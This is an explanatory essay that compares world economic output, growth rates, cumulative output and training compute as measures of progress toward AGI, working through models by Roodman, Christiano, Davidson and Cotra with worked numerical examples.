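# Economic output and compute as measures of progress toward advanced AI

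## What output, growth and compute measure

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do. Nobody can directly measure how far away it is, so forecasters track proxies: the world's output of goods and services, the growth rate of that output, the computing power that goes into AI, or the revenue of AI companies. How good a proxy is depends on what connects it to AI. The word "output" alone covers several quantities that can move in opposite directions in the same year.

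### Output, prices and running totals

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a period, usually a quarter or a year. It includes only final goods and services to avoid counting the same output twice. Callen's *Gross Domestic Product*, an explainer for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), gives the example of a bakery's flour, an intermediate input whose price is already included in the price of the bread. Statisticians can either count the bread alone or add up each firm's value added, which is its sales minus the inputs it bought from other firms. In principle, both methods give the same total.

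When a law firm buys access to a language model, that access is an intermediate input, like the flour a bakery buys, and it counts toward GDP only through the services the firm sells. A household's subscription is a final good and counts directly. Statisticians also leave out most unpaid work, so a baker who feeds his own family adds nothing to GDP by doing so.

Gross world product (GWP) is the sum of all countries' GDP. It was $118.4 trillion in 2025, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World*, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes from World Bank data. This figure is nominal, meaning it is measured in 2025 prices. Real output is output with price changes removed. Suppose a country makes only bread, and sells 100 loaves at $2 each in one year and 110 loaves at $3 each in the next. Its nominal output rises 65%, from $200 to $330. Its real output, with both years'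 loaves valued at the first year's price, rises 10%, from $200 to $220.

A deflator is the price index that converts between current-dollar and inflation-adjusted values. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the American accounts, defines the implicit price deflator in its *Glossary* as the current-dollar value divided by the inflation-adjusted value, times 100. For the bread country, that is 330 / 220 × 100 = 150. This is easy to calculate as long as the product stays the same. Once it improves, someone has to decide how much of the price reflects quality, and AI products improve very fast.

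In current dollars, world output rose by 6.0% between 2024 and 2025. The IMF puts real growth in 2025 at 3.5% and forecasts 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). Inflation explains only part of the gap between 6.0% and 3.5%. The World Bank converts each country's GDP at official exchange rates, so a weaker dollar raises the total even if production doesn't rise. The IMF instead averages countries' real growth rates, using weights based on purchasing power parity, the exchange rates at which different currencies buy the same goods.

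GDP is a flow, an amount per year. Cumulative output is a stock: all the output up to some date, added together. The five yearly flows from 2021 to 2025 in the World Bank series add up to about $539 trillion. Now suppose that world output fell by 10% in 2026. The flow would drop to $106.5 trillion, which would be a catastrophe by any ordinary standard. The stock would climb to about $645.5 trillion, a gain of 20%. A forecaster who watches growth would see a collapse in that year, and a forecaster who watches the running total would see another large step forward. (The sum is only an illustration. A serious cumulative series would use real output, because a 2021 dollar and a 2025 dollar do not buy the same things, and it would have to start much earlier than 2021.)

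### The production function

Economists describe how an economy turns inputs into output with a production function:

Y = A · F(K, L)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour, and F is the rule that combines capital and labour. A is total factor productivity, the amount of output an economy gets from a given quantity of capital and labour. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a paper by two researchers at the institute Epoch AI, uses a common version, Y = A · L^0.7 · K^0.3. If capital and labour both double, output doubles. If capital alone doubles, output rises by only 23%, because each worker is spread across more machines. If capital, labour and A all double, output quadruples.

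Economists don't observe A directly, so they calculate its growth as a remainder. If output grows by 3% in a year, labour by 1% and capital by 3%, the two inputs account for roughly 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6 percentage points of output growth. The other 1.4 points are counted as growth in total factor productivity, which includes the effects of better techniques and any errors in measuring output, labour or capital.

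AI could enter this formula in three places. Chips and data centres are capital. An AI system that does a person's job is closer to labour, and Erdil and Besiroglu let L include both digital and human workers. AI that does research would raise A.

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) calls an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Capital is accumulable because people invest part of what they produce in new machines. Labour was accumulable too when more food led to a larger population. In rich countries this stopped around 1880, as families began to have fewer children while incomes rose. If AI systems could replace workers, more output would again lead to more labour, because people could spend it on chips and electricity. Models that predict very fast growth do so mainly because of this change.

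### Compute

Compute is the computing work available to AI or used by it. The basic unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication. Erdil and Besiroglu use the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's best guess that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP a second, or about 3 × 10^22 a year.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts also count hardware in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and a chip that does twice as many operations a second counts as two H100-equivalents. The economists Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate in *Measuring the AI Economy* that AI compute in the United States grew from 1.09 million H100-equivalents in 2023 to 10.7 million in 2025. They add that counting operations probably understates how much chips have improved, because newer chips also have more memory and faster connections.

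The difference between a stock and a flow also matters for compute. The number of H100-equivalents installed is a stock, the operations those chips perform in a year are a flow, and a model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it.

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to train a model to a fixed level of performance. Korinek and McKelvey use an estimate that this requirement falls by about two thirds each year, which is a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. Counting only chips misses that gain, so forecasters often multiply physical compute by algorithmic efficiency and track the result as "effective compute".

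### AGI, transformative AI and explosive growth

Authors disagree about whether AGI must match a typical person or an expert, whether it must do physical work, and whether its cost matters. Cost makes a large difference to any economic proxy. Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, imagines a human-level AGI so huge that an hour of its thinking costs $10,000. It would be AGI on almost anyone's definition, but for a while most employers would have no use for it. Erdil and Besiroglu mostly use an economic condition instead, which is that AI can substitute for human labour across most or all tasks in the economy.

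Transformative AI is defined by its economic effect. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote an influential forecast of AI timelines at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, defined it (in the wording that Kokotajlo quotes) as software that causes "a tenfold acceleration in the rate of growth of the world economy", assuming that people use it wherever it would be profitable. A program could therefore qualify even if regulators kept it off the market or firms had not yet installed it. Her colleague Davidson paraphrases the idea as AI that drives GWP to grow by about 20–30% a year, which omits the assumption about use. The two versions can give different dates, because under Cotra's definition transformative AI can exist before measured growth changes.

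Davidson defines explosive growth purely in terms of output, as growth in gross world product above 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. The world economy doubles in a little over 23 years at 3% annual growth and in about two years and eight months at 30%.

Erdil and Besiroglu tighten the definition by requiring real GWP in a year to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. This rules out recoveries. If a disaster cut world output from 100 to 70, a rebound to 95 would be growth of 36%, but it would not be a sign of advanced AI. They also specify that the figures are the ones statistical agencies produce, under conditions at least as good as those in today's leading economies, so unmeasured growth does not count.

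### From output to AI and back

Almost every argument about these proxies concerns some part of a single chain:

1. Output pays for AI resources. Chips, electricity and researchers' salaries all come out of what the world produces, and how much AI gets depends on total output and on the share of it that people choose to spend this way. The share is still small. Korinek and McKelvey put US spending on AI compute at $219 billion in 2025, which is less than 0.2% of GWP.
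2. Resources produce capability. Developers use some of their compute for training and research, which yields better models, and the rest for inference, which means running finished models for users. Data on the split are so scarce that Korinek and McKelvey simply assume it is about half and half.
3. Capability raises production. Firms have to adopt the systems and reorganise work around them, and the systems have to be good at tasks that people will pay for. High scores on standard tests do not guarantee that.
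4. Statistics record production. Statistical agencies have to notice the extra output and give it a sensible price. A free chatbot brings in no sales revenue for them to count, however useful people find it.

The chain can also form a loop, since extra output gives the world more to spend on AI. In Davidson's version, more ideas lead to more output, more output leads to more AI systems, and more AI systems lead to more ideas.

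People want a proxy for three different purposes. One is to track inputs. The forecaster assumes that advanced AI takes a certain quantity of resources or accumulated effort, then estimates how much the world has already put in and how soon it will supply the rest. This use depends on the links from output to resources and from resources to capability. It does not matter much if the national accounts miss what AI produces.

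A proxy can also be a sign that transformative AI has already arrived. If world output suddenly began to double every few years, the forecaster would conclude that such AI was already at work. That inference relies on the later part of the chain, from capability to production to published figures, so any delay there would also delay the sign.

The remaining purpose is to measure present progress, meaning how capable or useful AI is today compared with last year. A quantity can serve one of these purposes well and another poorly. For example, world growth might stay at 3% until the year it jumps. The jump would be a good sign that advanced AI had arrived, but growth would have provided almost no information about progress before then.

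Forecasters hold five views about which quantity to watch. Some think cumulative output is the best measure of progress, because the wealth and knowledge that AI developers draw on have built up along with everything else the world has produced. Others prefer compute, because AI developers use it directly and it can grow at a very different pace from the economy. A third group watches the growth rate and expects advanced AI to show up as a large and lasting acceleration in world output. Kokotajlo thinks output is misleading because he cares about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and this could come years before or after growth picks up. Korinek and McKelvey propose measuring the AI sector separately, with an "AI GDP" that treats it as a country trading with the human economy.

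## The case for cumulative economic output as a measure of progress

The simplest case for cumulative output assumes that building AGI takes a fixed amount of work. The running total of world output then measures how much of that work people have already done. None of the works discussed below makes this case in full, so the version here combines parts of their arguments.

The closest thing to a direct statement of this case comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), he used FAI to mean friendly AI, or AI whose goals are good for people. He thought people who worry about AI should want a slower economy, because slower growth "lengthens the deadline" set by unfriendly AI. He argued that safety work depends on insights that build on one another, while ordinary AI work can absorb more people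 and computing at once.

A commenter under the post objected to Yudkowsky that if a slower economy leaves the proportions of different kinds of work unchanged, both sorts of AI come later and their relative odds stay the same. A forecaster who uses output to measure progress toward AI must make the same assumption, that AI work's share stays constant.

### How resources accumulate

Write Y for world output per year and s for the share of it that goes to work that advances AI. The resources accumulated by time t are

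R(t) = ∫ s · Y dt

where the integral runs over all years up to t. If s is constant, R is just s times cumulative output. The forecaster doesn't even need to know what s is. If AGI takes twice the resources that the world has spent so far, it arrives when cumulative output has doubled, whether s is 0.1% or 10%.

If output has always grown at a constant rate g, cumulative output equals current annual output divided by g. At 3% growth, that is 1/0.03, or about 33 years of output at today's level. Cumulative output then doubles about every 23 years, as does annual output.

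Now suppose that growth changes today. At a new growth rate h, the world produces (e^(hT) − 1)/h years' worth of today's output over the next T years. Setting this equal to 33.3 gives the time until cumulative output doubles:

| Growth from now on | Years until cumulative output doubles |
|---|---|
| 4% | 21.2 |
| 3% | 23.1 |
| 2% | 25.5 |
| 1% | 28.8 |
| 0% | 33.3 |

In this model, slower growth delays AI only slightly. If growth dropped from 3% to 2% for 25 years, the world would end up more than a fifth poorer than under 3% growth, and AGI would come less than two and a half years later. Yudkowsky wrote that he would prefer worlds in which unfriendly AI arrives by default in 2055 rather than 2035. If 3% growth would have brought AGI in 2035, world output would have had to shrink by about 1.5% a year from 2013 to postpone it until 2055.

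The share s matters far more. If the world doubled it today and output kept growing at 3%, accumulated resources would double in 13.5 years instead of 23. The share of output that goes to AI has risen steeply in recent years, which weakens an argument that holds it constant. A defender could broaden the definition of "work that advances AI" to include power grids, universities and the chip factories that developed by making parts for phones and games. That broader share is probably steadier than the budgets of AI companies, but it is also much harder to measure.

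Rising wages cause another difficulty. *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a reply to Yudkowsky, argues that the number of AI researchers need not change much when the economy becomes more productive. If output per person and researchers' salaries both double, a constant share of output buys the same number of researchers as before. But the post argues that each researcher gets more done, because things like self-driving cars free up hours for research, as if everyone had a longer career. If so, doubling output still means roughly twice as much research. But if people don't think any faster or longer as they get richer, cumulative output overstates progress and a count of researchers would be a better measure.

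### A forecast in dollars instead of years

A question on the forecasting site Metaculus uses economic output, rather than dates, as the scale for predicting AGI. In *What will be the real world GDP* (2020), written by Matthew Barnett, users estimate world GDP in the year that someone deploys AGI. The median estimate from 52 forecasters is about $166 trillion, and the middle half of the distribution runs from about $120 trillion to $410 trillion.

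The headline question specifies "real" GDP but gives no base year, and the choice of price base alone moves the projected date by nearly ten years. In 2025 dollars at market exchange rates, world output was $118.4 trillion in 2025 and would have to grow another 40% to reach $166 trillion, which would happen around 2037 at 3% annual growth. In 1990 dollars adjusted for purchasing power, which some long-run growth studies use, output was only about $74 trillion in 2019 and would reach $166 trillion around 2046 at the same growth rate.

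A high forecast of economic output at AGI could also mean either that AGI comes late or that it comes soon after a boom. On a related question, Metaculus users expect the first year with GDP 25% above every earlier year to come about 3.4 years after AGI, so most of them probably don't expect a boom before AGI. In that case, their output forecasts are effectively forecasts of when AGI will arrive, and they don't agree on output any more than on dates. The 75th percentile forecast is 3.4 times the 25th, and an economy growing at 3% a year takes more than 40 years to grow that much.

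### Growth that speeds up with size

The accumulation argument does not include a reason why more output should lead to better technology, but its supporters can turn to models of growth over thousands of years for one.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reviews these models and builds one of his own. One of his main influences is a model that the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993. It works as a loop:

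1. Before about 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, so extra food mostly led to extra people.
2. More people have more ideas, since each person has some chance of hitting on an improvement.
3. Everybody can use the same idea at once, which is not true of a field or a plough. A larger population therefore produces more improvements without having to divide them up.
4. Better techniques raise output, which feeds still more people.

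Each time round, there are more people looking for ideas, so the next round goes faster. The simplest equation for this is

growth rate of y = k · y^B

where y is population or output and k is a constant. If B is zero, growth is exponential and doublings always take the same time. If B is above zero, growth speeds up as y gets larger, and y reaches infinity on a definite date. *1960* (2019), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, illustrates this with a world of 100 million people in AD 1 and a doubling time of 1,000 years. If every doubling takes half as long as the last (1,000 years, then 500, then 250), infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years.

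In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted this equation to world population and projected an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. Roodman interprets the choice of a Friday the 13th as a joke in his plain-language account, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a different pattern, describing two million years of world output as a sum of exponential growth modes: hunting, farming and industry. Each mode grew at a constant rate, more than a hundred times faster than the mode before it, and took over once it was large enough. If another mode follows the same pattern, the world economy could double in days or weeks. There would be little warning from growth rates, because they stay steady until the new mode is big enough to notice. For a clue to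 the timing, Hanson also uses output, comparing how far the economy has grown in its current mode with how far it grew in earlier ones.

In *Hyperbolic growth*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggests measuring history in economic doublings instead of calendar years. The first doubling after AD 0 took 1,000 years. The next ones took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20 years, and the latest one on his list has taken more than 20. Someone in 10,000 BC who wanted to date any ambitious technology, from space travel to automated fishing, would have been right to within a few percent by guessing the date of the industrial revolution. They could have guessed that date fairly well by predicting "a few doublings from now". Christiano thinks people today should likewise ask when the economy will double every few years, which he expects in roughly 20 to 80 years.

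We can also use his list to check the 33-year figure above, which assumed that output had always grown at 3%. If the latest doubling took 20 years, all output since AD 0 adds up to about 34 years of output at the final level. More than 60% of that comes from the last two doublings, and the first millennium contributes less than a year and a half. The assumption therefore gives about the right total, even though actual growth was nowhere near a steady 3%.

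Roodman's own model adds randomness to the equation above. He starts with world output of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (4 million people at $400 each) and ends with $73.6 trillion in 2019. He estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next takes about 14 and the one after that about 9.

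Roodman simulated 10,000 possible futures from 2019 onwards. In the median one, output becomes infinite in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Davidson reports in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the same model gives a 50% chance that growth will reach 30% a year by 2043.

Roodman takes the projection of infinite output in 2047 as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, not as a literal forecast. The economy might boom, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse if growth destroys something it depends on, such as natural resources.

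### The slowdown since the 1960s

Christiano's doublings stop getting shorter after 1975. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise reports that growth fell well behind its accelerating trend during the 20th century and that the acceleration reversed over the last 50 years. A commenter on Christiano's post puts annual world growth at about 6% in 1965 and about 3.5% three doublings later. The commenter argues that three doublings had always brought faster growth in earlier history, so growth may already have peaked.

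Christiano answers that a forecast of slow growth is also an extrapolation, and from a much shorter record. He still bets on acceleration. In the path he sketches, economic output completes a doubling in 2025, and the next four doublings take ten, five, two and one years, though he says he has little idea whether this will begin in 2025, 2045 or 2075. Doubling in ten years requires growth of about 7% a year. The IMF's figures for 2025 and 2026 are less than half that, so there is no sign yet of the path that begins in 2025.

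Roodman's curve has a worse version of the same problem. Without the random shocks, its growth rate in any year is roughly 1/B divided by the number of years left until the explosion. For 2025 that is 1.8/22, or about 8%, more than twice the rate the IMF reports.

Roodman found part of this misfit himself. For each date, he fitted the model only to earlier data and checked where the real figure fell among the simulated ones. World output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 came out above the 90th percentile each time, and all four figures since 1990 were low. If the model were right, the percentiles would be spread evenly. This pattern looks more like a sudden break in the 19th century, followed by a calmer period with different growth dynamics. Roodman replies that history has seen other slowdowns, and that each ended in a burst of innovation. That is a fair reason not to rule out another acceleration,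 but it doesn't support expecting one by 2047.

Some of the slowdown may depend on how output is measured. Christiano used a series by the economist Brad DeLong that leaves out an allowance for new kinds of goods. DeLong prefers the version that includes it, which shows faster growth.

People still disagree enough about the prospect of fast economic growth to bet on it. *Growth bet* (2026) sets out a wager in which the fast-growth side stakes $1 against $4. That side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, official US real GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest level recorded up to a year earlier. The odds imply a 20% probability that this will happen.

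### Why acceleration stopped

Davidson's point about accumulable labour also explains why growth accelerated for so long and then became steady. As long as extra output led to extra workers, there were increasing returns to labour, capital and technology together. After the demographic transition, the shift to smaller families in richer countries, extra output still led to more capital and better technology, but no longer to more workers. The returns to capital and technology alone were too small to keep growth accelerating. Growth in rich economies became steady because a growing number of researchers made up for new ideas becoming harder to find.

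Under this explanation, growth can only speed up again once AI replaces human labour. Extending the old growth curve to 2047 therefore assumes that such AI will arrive in time, so the curve can't also be evidence for when it will arrive.

Roodman doubts that population explains so much. American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet American output per person has grown by a steady 1.7% a year since 1820. If population growth had sustained that rate, the rate should have fallen. He concludes that economists have no simple theory of why growth has been so constant, and that the constancy could be temporary. The two accounts are more compatible than they appear, however, because the number of researchers can grow faster than the population if a larger share of people go into research.

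AI Impacts leaves open whether growth sped up because the economy got bigger or because the population did. If a bigger economy was enough by itself, cumulative output is still a reasonable measure of progress in a rich, ageing world. If faster growth required more people, output only looked like a good measure because it rose and fell with population for thousands of years.

### How much depends on ancient data

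The growth models also rely on figures that nobody recorded at the time. Ancient China and Rome took censuses, but the first two points in Roodman's series are 5,000 years apart and rest on rough guesses. He did not start the series a million years ago because the numbers that far back are even more conjectural. Output estimates for years before 1800 are largely population estimates multiplied by a subsistence income, so they provide little independent evidence about the economy.

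In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel found that the result depends on which part of the record one uses. If a key parameter is estimated from more recent data, the model may no longer predict that growth accelerates towards infinity. He also suspects that the model overstates how much innovation contributed to growth before modern times, although he describes his reading on the history of agriculture as shallow. He thinks the industrial revolution was plausibly a one-time transition from slow to fast growth. Roodman's three high results in a row, from 1820 to 1913, fit that view well.

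These doubts seriously weaken the 2047 forecast but affect the accumulation argument much less, because output in the distant past adds so little to the total. Doubling every figure for years before 1000 on Christiano's list would raise cumulative output by about 4%.

### Counting trials

Davidson's *Report on Semi-informative Priors* (2021) offers a way to forecast AGI from accumulated effort without any theory of growth. It treats the search for AGI as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of success. A forecaster first chooses p, the probability of success on the very first trial, perhaps by looking at how often other ambitious research projects succeed. The method then represents this starting opinion as a set of imaginary past trials, one of which succeeded. That imaginary success is the "virtual success". After n real trials that all failed, the chance of success on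 the next one is

1 / (n + 1/p)

Before any trials, n is zero and the formula gives p. If p is 1/300 and 70 trials have failed, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/370, or about 0.27%. If p is 1/2, the formula becomes 1/(n + 2), an old rule by the mathematician Laplace, and the chance after 70 failures is 1/72. Each failure lowers the estimate a little, but it never reaches zero. The chance of at least one success in the next m trials is m / (n + m + 1/p − 1).

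The prior is only "semi-informative" because it excludes evidence about how capable current AI systems are. A forecaster is supposed to start from it and then adjust for that evidence, which is considerable by 2026.

The forecaster also has to decide what counts as a trial. It could be a calendar year, a year of one researcher's work, an increment of compute, or a fixed amount of world output. The last option turns the accumulation argument into probabilities. The table shows how much the choice matters. It keeps p at 1/300 and starts the count in 1956, when a summer workshop gave the field of AI its name. Each row treats the world's total input from 1956 to 2025, measured in that row's unit, as 70 failed trials. The inputs are illustrative, and past output grows at 3% a year in every row.

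| What counts as a trial | Assumption about the next ten years | New trials | Chance of AGI in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | None needed | 10 | 2.6% |
| A fixed amount of world output | 3% growth | 28 | 7.0% |
| A fixed amount of world output | 2% growth | 26.5 | 6.7% |
| A fixed number of researcher-years | The total so far doubles | 70 | 16% |
| A fixed percentage increase in compute | Twice the average past pace | 20 | 5.1% |
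| A fixed number of operations | Total compute triples every year | 4.1 million | Over 99.9% |

If output is the unit, a fall in economic growth from 3% to 2% lowers the chance by only 0.3 percentage points. Using researcher-years instead more than doubles the chance, because the field is growing faster than the world economy in this example.

The two compute rows show that the choice of increment also matters. If a trial is a fixed number of operations, ten years of tripling produce about 59,000 times as much compute as all the previous years combined, and AGI looks nearly certain. That forecast is sensible only if the trillionth operation is as likely to bring success as the first. If a trial is a percentage increase, each doubling of compute counts the same as the last, much as each doubling of output does on Christiano's clock, and the chance of AGI falls to about 5%. The formula doesn't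 help a forecaster choose between output and compute, or between kinds of increment. That choice requires evidence about what AI progress depends on.

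## The case for compute as the better measure

Many forecasters measure progress toward advanced AI in compute. They think this progress depends mainly on how many operations developers can afford, and that the wider economy matters because it pays for those operations.

Operations are easy to compare across time. Nobody needs a deflator to compare a training run of 10^22 FLOP in 2018 with one of the same size in 2025. The count also reflects both spending and hardware progress. If a developer spends the same $10 million as two years ago on chips that do twice as many operations per dollar, its compute doubles.

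Compute is also more directly tied to AI than GDP is. The case for cumulative output assumes that AI's share of output stays constant, an assumption that counting operations doesn't require. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, reports that the compute used to train leading systems doubled every six months over the previous decade, roughly a million-fold increase. At 3% annual growth, world output rises by about a third in ten years, which does little to explain how much AI changed.

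The best evidence for compute comes from scaling laws. Researchers trained many models of different sizes and found that prediction errors fall smoothly as a model gets more training data and more parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), both of which require more compute. A developer can therefore train some small models, fit a curve, and estimate how well a much larger model will predict text. Nobody has a comparable curve for GDP. But the scaling curve only covers prediction, so developers still have to test a model to find out how much better it gets at fixing software or running a business as its prediction errors fall.

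Besides compute, developers also need researchers, data and tasks for their models to practise on. The argument is that compute is the bottleneck, because a company that can spend billions on chips can usually pay for the rest.

### Effective compute

Forecasters usually write effective compute as a product:

effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency equals 1 in a base year. If a later method reaches the same performance with a tenth of the operations, its efficiency is 10, and each of its operations counts as ten base-year operations.

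Korinek's growth rates make a convenient example. Spending on the largest training runs has nearly tripled each year, operations per dollar have doubled every two years, and algorithms have become about 2.5 times as efficient each year. For the starting price, Davidson, in his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), has an Nvidia A100 chip renting for about $1 an hour, which works out at roughly 4 × 10^17 operations per dollar. Suppose a company begins with a $100 million run and every trend continues for four years:

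| | Growth per year | At the start | After four years | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 2.83× | $100 million | $6.4 billion | 64× |
| Operations per dollar | 1.41× | 4 × 10^17 | 1.6 × 10^18 | 4× |
| Physical compute (FLOP) | 4× | 4 × 10^25 | 10^28 | 256× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2.5× | 1 | 39 | 39× |
| Effective compute | 10× | 4 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^29 | 10,000× |

On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for 45% of the growth in effective compute, better algorithms for 40% and better chips for 15%. Spending is also the factor that the economy limits most directly. If the company's budget grew by only 3% a year, in line with world output, effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of tenfold, and the same 10,000-fold increase would take about seven years.

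### Cotra's biological anchors

To turn growth in compute into a date, a forecaster needs to know how much compute is enough. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, looked to biology for an estimate (TAI is transformative AI). Her main method has four steps:

1. Estimate what it takes to run the model. Cotra's central guess is 10^16 operations a second, ten times the estimate for a human brain, to allow for the relatively crude designs of 2020.
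2. Estimate the model's size. The neural networks of the time had a fairly stable ratio of operations to parameters. From that ratio she gets about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in a brain.
3. Estimate how many training examples a model of that size needs, using a scaling law.
4. Estimate how long each example lasts. Cotra calls this the effective horizon, and it is roughly how long the model has to work before it finds out whether it did well.

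Multiplying the results gives the training requirement:

training FLOP = operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

Suppose the model does 10^16 operations a second and needs 10^15 examples. Training then takes 10^31 FLOP if each example lasts one second, and 3 × 10^38 if each lasts a year. Cotra's median estimates cover almost the same range, from about 10^31 to 10^38, and she names the length of an example, or horizon, as her biggest source of uncertainty. A customer service call lasts a few minutes at most, and a model can get feedback after every word on much of what it has to learn for the call, such as producing sensible English. But natural selection shaped human abilities over generations that lasted years, and a transformative model may need abilities of that kind.

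Short, medium and long horizons account for three of Cotra's six anchors. The lifetime anchor is the number of operations a brain performs while a child grows up. At 3 × 10^22 a year, that is about 10^24 over 30 years. By the estimate in a 2023 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, training OpenAI's GPT-4 took roughly that many operations, so the lifetime anchor turned out to be too low. The evolution anchor adds up the operations of all the nervous systems in the history of animal evolution. The genome anchor assumes that a model needs about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. Cotra gave each anchor a weight, combined them into a single probability distribution, and reserved 10% of the probability for the case that every anchor was too low.

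She then projected how much compute a developer could afford. In her forecast, operations per dollar double every 2.5 years, and algorithmic efficiency doubles at roughly the same rate. Spending on the largest training run rises quickly to about $200 billion and then grows 3% a year. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of the distribution that falls within what a developer could afford by then. This probability reaches 50% around 2053.

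Economic output still matters in this forecast, because once spending reaches $200 billion it grows at 3% a year, about as fast as the world economy. Spending then stays at a constant share of output, as in the argument for cumulative output. But by then output hardly affects the date, because nearly all the growth in effective compute comes from improvements in chips and algorithms. With spending growing at 3%, effective compute grows about 1.8-fold a year and takes 3.9 years to increase tenfold. If the economy and spending grew at only 1%, the tenfold increase would take 4.1 years.

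### What Bio Anchors got wrong

In 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040. Scott Alexander compared her forecast with later data in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). Her projections for spending and chip prices held up well. Her main error was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when they became about three times as efficient each year. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year rather than the 3.6-fold her forecast implied.

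An error of that size shifts the projected date by about ten years. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. If transformative AI needs 10^35 FLOP, training compute must grow by a factor of 10^12, which takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and less than 12 at 10.7-fold.

Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of the forecast. She relied mainly on a study of six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019, in which the compute needed to match the oldest model halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, since researchers can aim directly at a narrow image test but can't do that for a system nobody has built. Her argument was reasonable, but later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 image model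 was an easy task.

The miss also shows a weakness in effective compute as a measure. People can count dollars and chips but can only infer algorithmic efficiency from how models perform, much as economists infer total factor productivity from the growth that labor and capital don't explain. If a model improves more than its physical compute predicts, a researcher can always credit the difference to algorithms. Effective compute will then track performance closely, partly because it was calculated from performance. Counting only physical operations would avoid this problem, but it would have missed nearly half of the growth since 2020.

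Alexander's view that Cotra's date was about twenty years too late is partly a forecast. Forecasters can check her growth rates against data since 2020, but nobody can fully test her estimate of how much compute is enough until someone trains a transformative model. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, had already defended a more modest use of the method in Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, while agreeing with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. Even as a bound, Cotra's forecast was too confident, because it gave less than a 10% chance to AGI arriving as early as many forecasters now expect. The researcher Marius Hobbhahn had pointed out in 2022 that one reason was her use of single values, instead of ranges, for chip prices and algorithmic progress.

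### Davidson's compute-centric model

In Cotra's forecast, AI systems don't speed up the development of better ones. Davidson added that effect in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. He asked when AGI will arrive, and also how long it will take to get there from AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks.

Each task counts in proportion to what people earned from it in 2020. AI can "readily" perform a task if using it would be profitable and organisations could make the necessary changes within a year. Workers earn about half of the world's roughly $100 trillion in output, so AI that automated 20% of their tasks could add around $10 trillion a year. These milestones describe what AI could do if organisations made the effort, and actual use may come later.

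Davidson's best guess is that AGI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can perform 20% of tasks, or about 10^36 FLOP against 10^32 with the algorithms of 2020. He considers anything from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100 million plausible. The evidence behind the guess is thin, as he says himself:

- GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2. Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might be enough, which suggests a factor of about 100,000.
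- In people, a brain that is 10% bigger goes with about 5 extra IQ points. "Extrapolating heroically", in his words, a brain ten times as big would gain about 120 points, which seems like enough to cross the gap. A model ten times as big might need 100 times the training compute.
- If AI can learn 20% of tasks from examples a few seconds long, but the rest require examples that last months, the factor is above 100,000.
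- Automating part of a job is awkward, because its tasks depend on one another. AI that can take over a fifth of the work with little reorganisation might be nearly good enough to take over all of it. That points to a smaller gap.

The feedback from automation works in steps. Say AI takes over half of all research tasks. The researchers move to the other half and do twice as much of it, while AI keeps up on its own half, so research output at least doubles. It can rise further, since developers can run many copies of an AI system, until the tasks that still need people hold everything up. If AI automates a share x of tasks, Davidson's formula for the increase in output is

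between 1 / (1 − x) and 1 / (1 − x)^3

The upper limit reflects his best guess about how severe the bottleneck is. Research speeds up by a factor of 1.25 to 1.95 with 20% of tasks automated, and by a factor of 4 to 64 with 75% automated. Faster research produces better chips and algorithms. These raise effective compute, which lets AI automate more tasks. The wider economy also grows faster and can pay for larger training runs.

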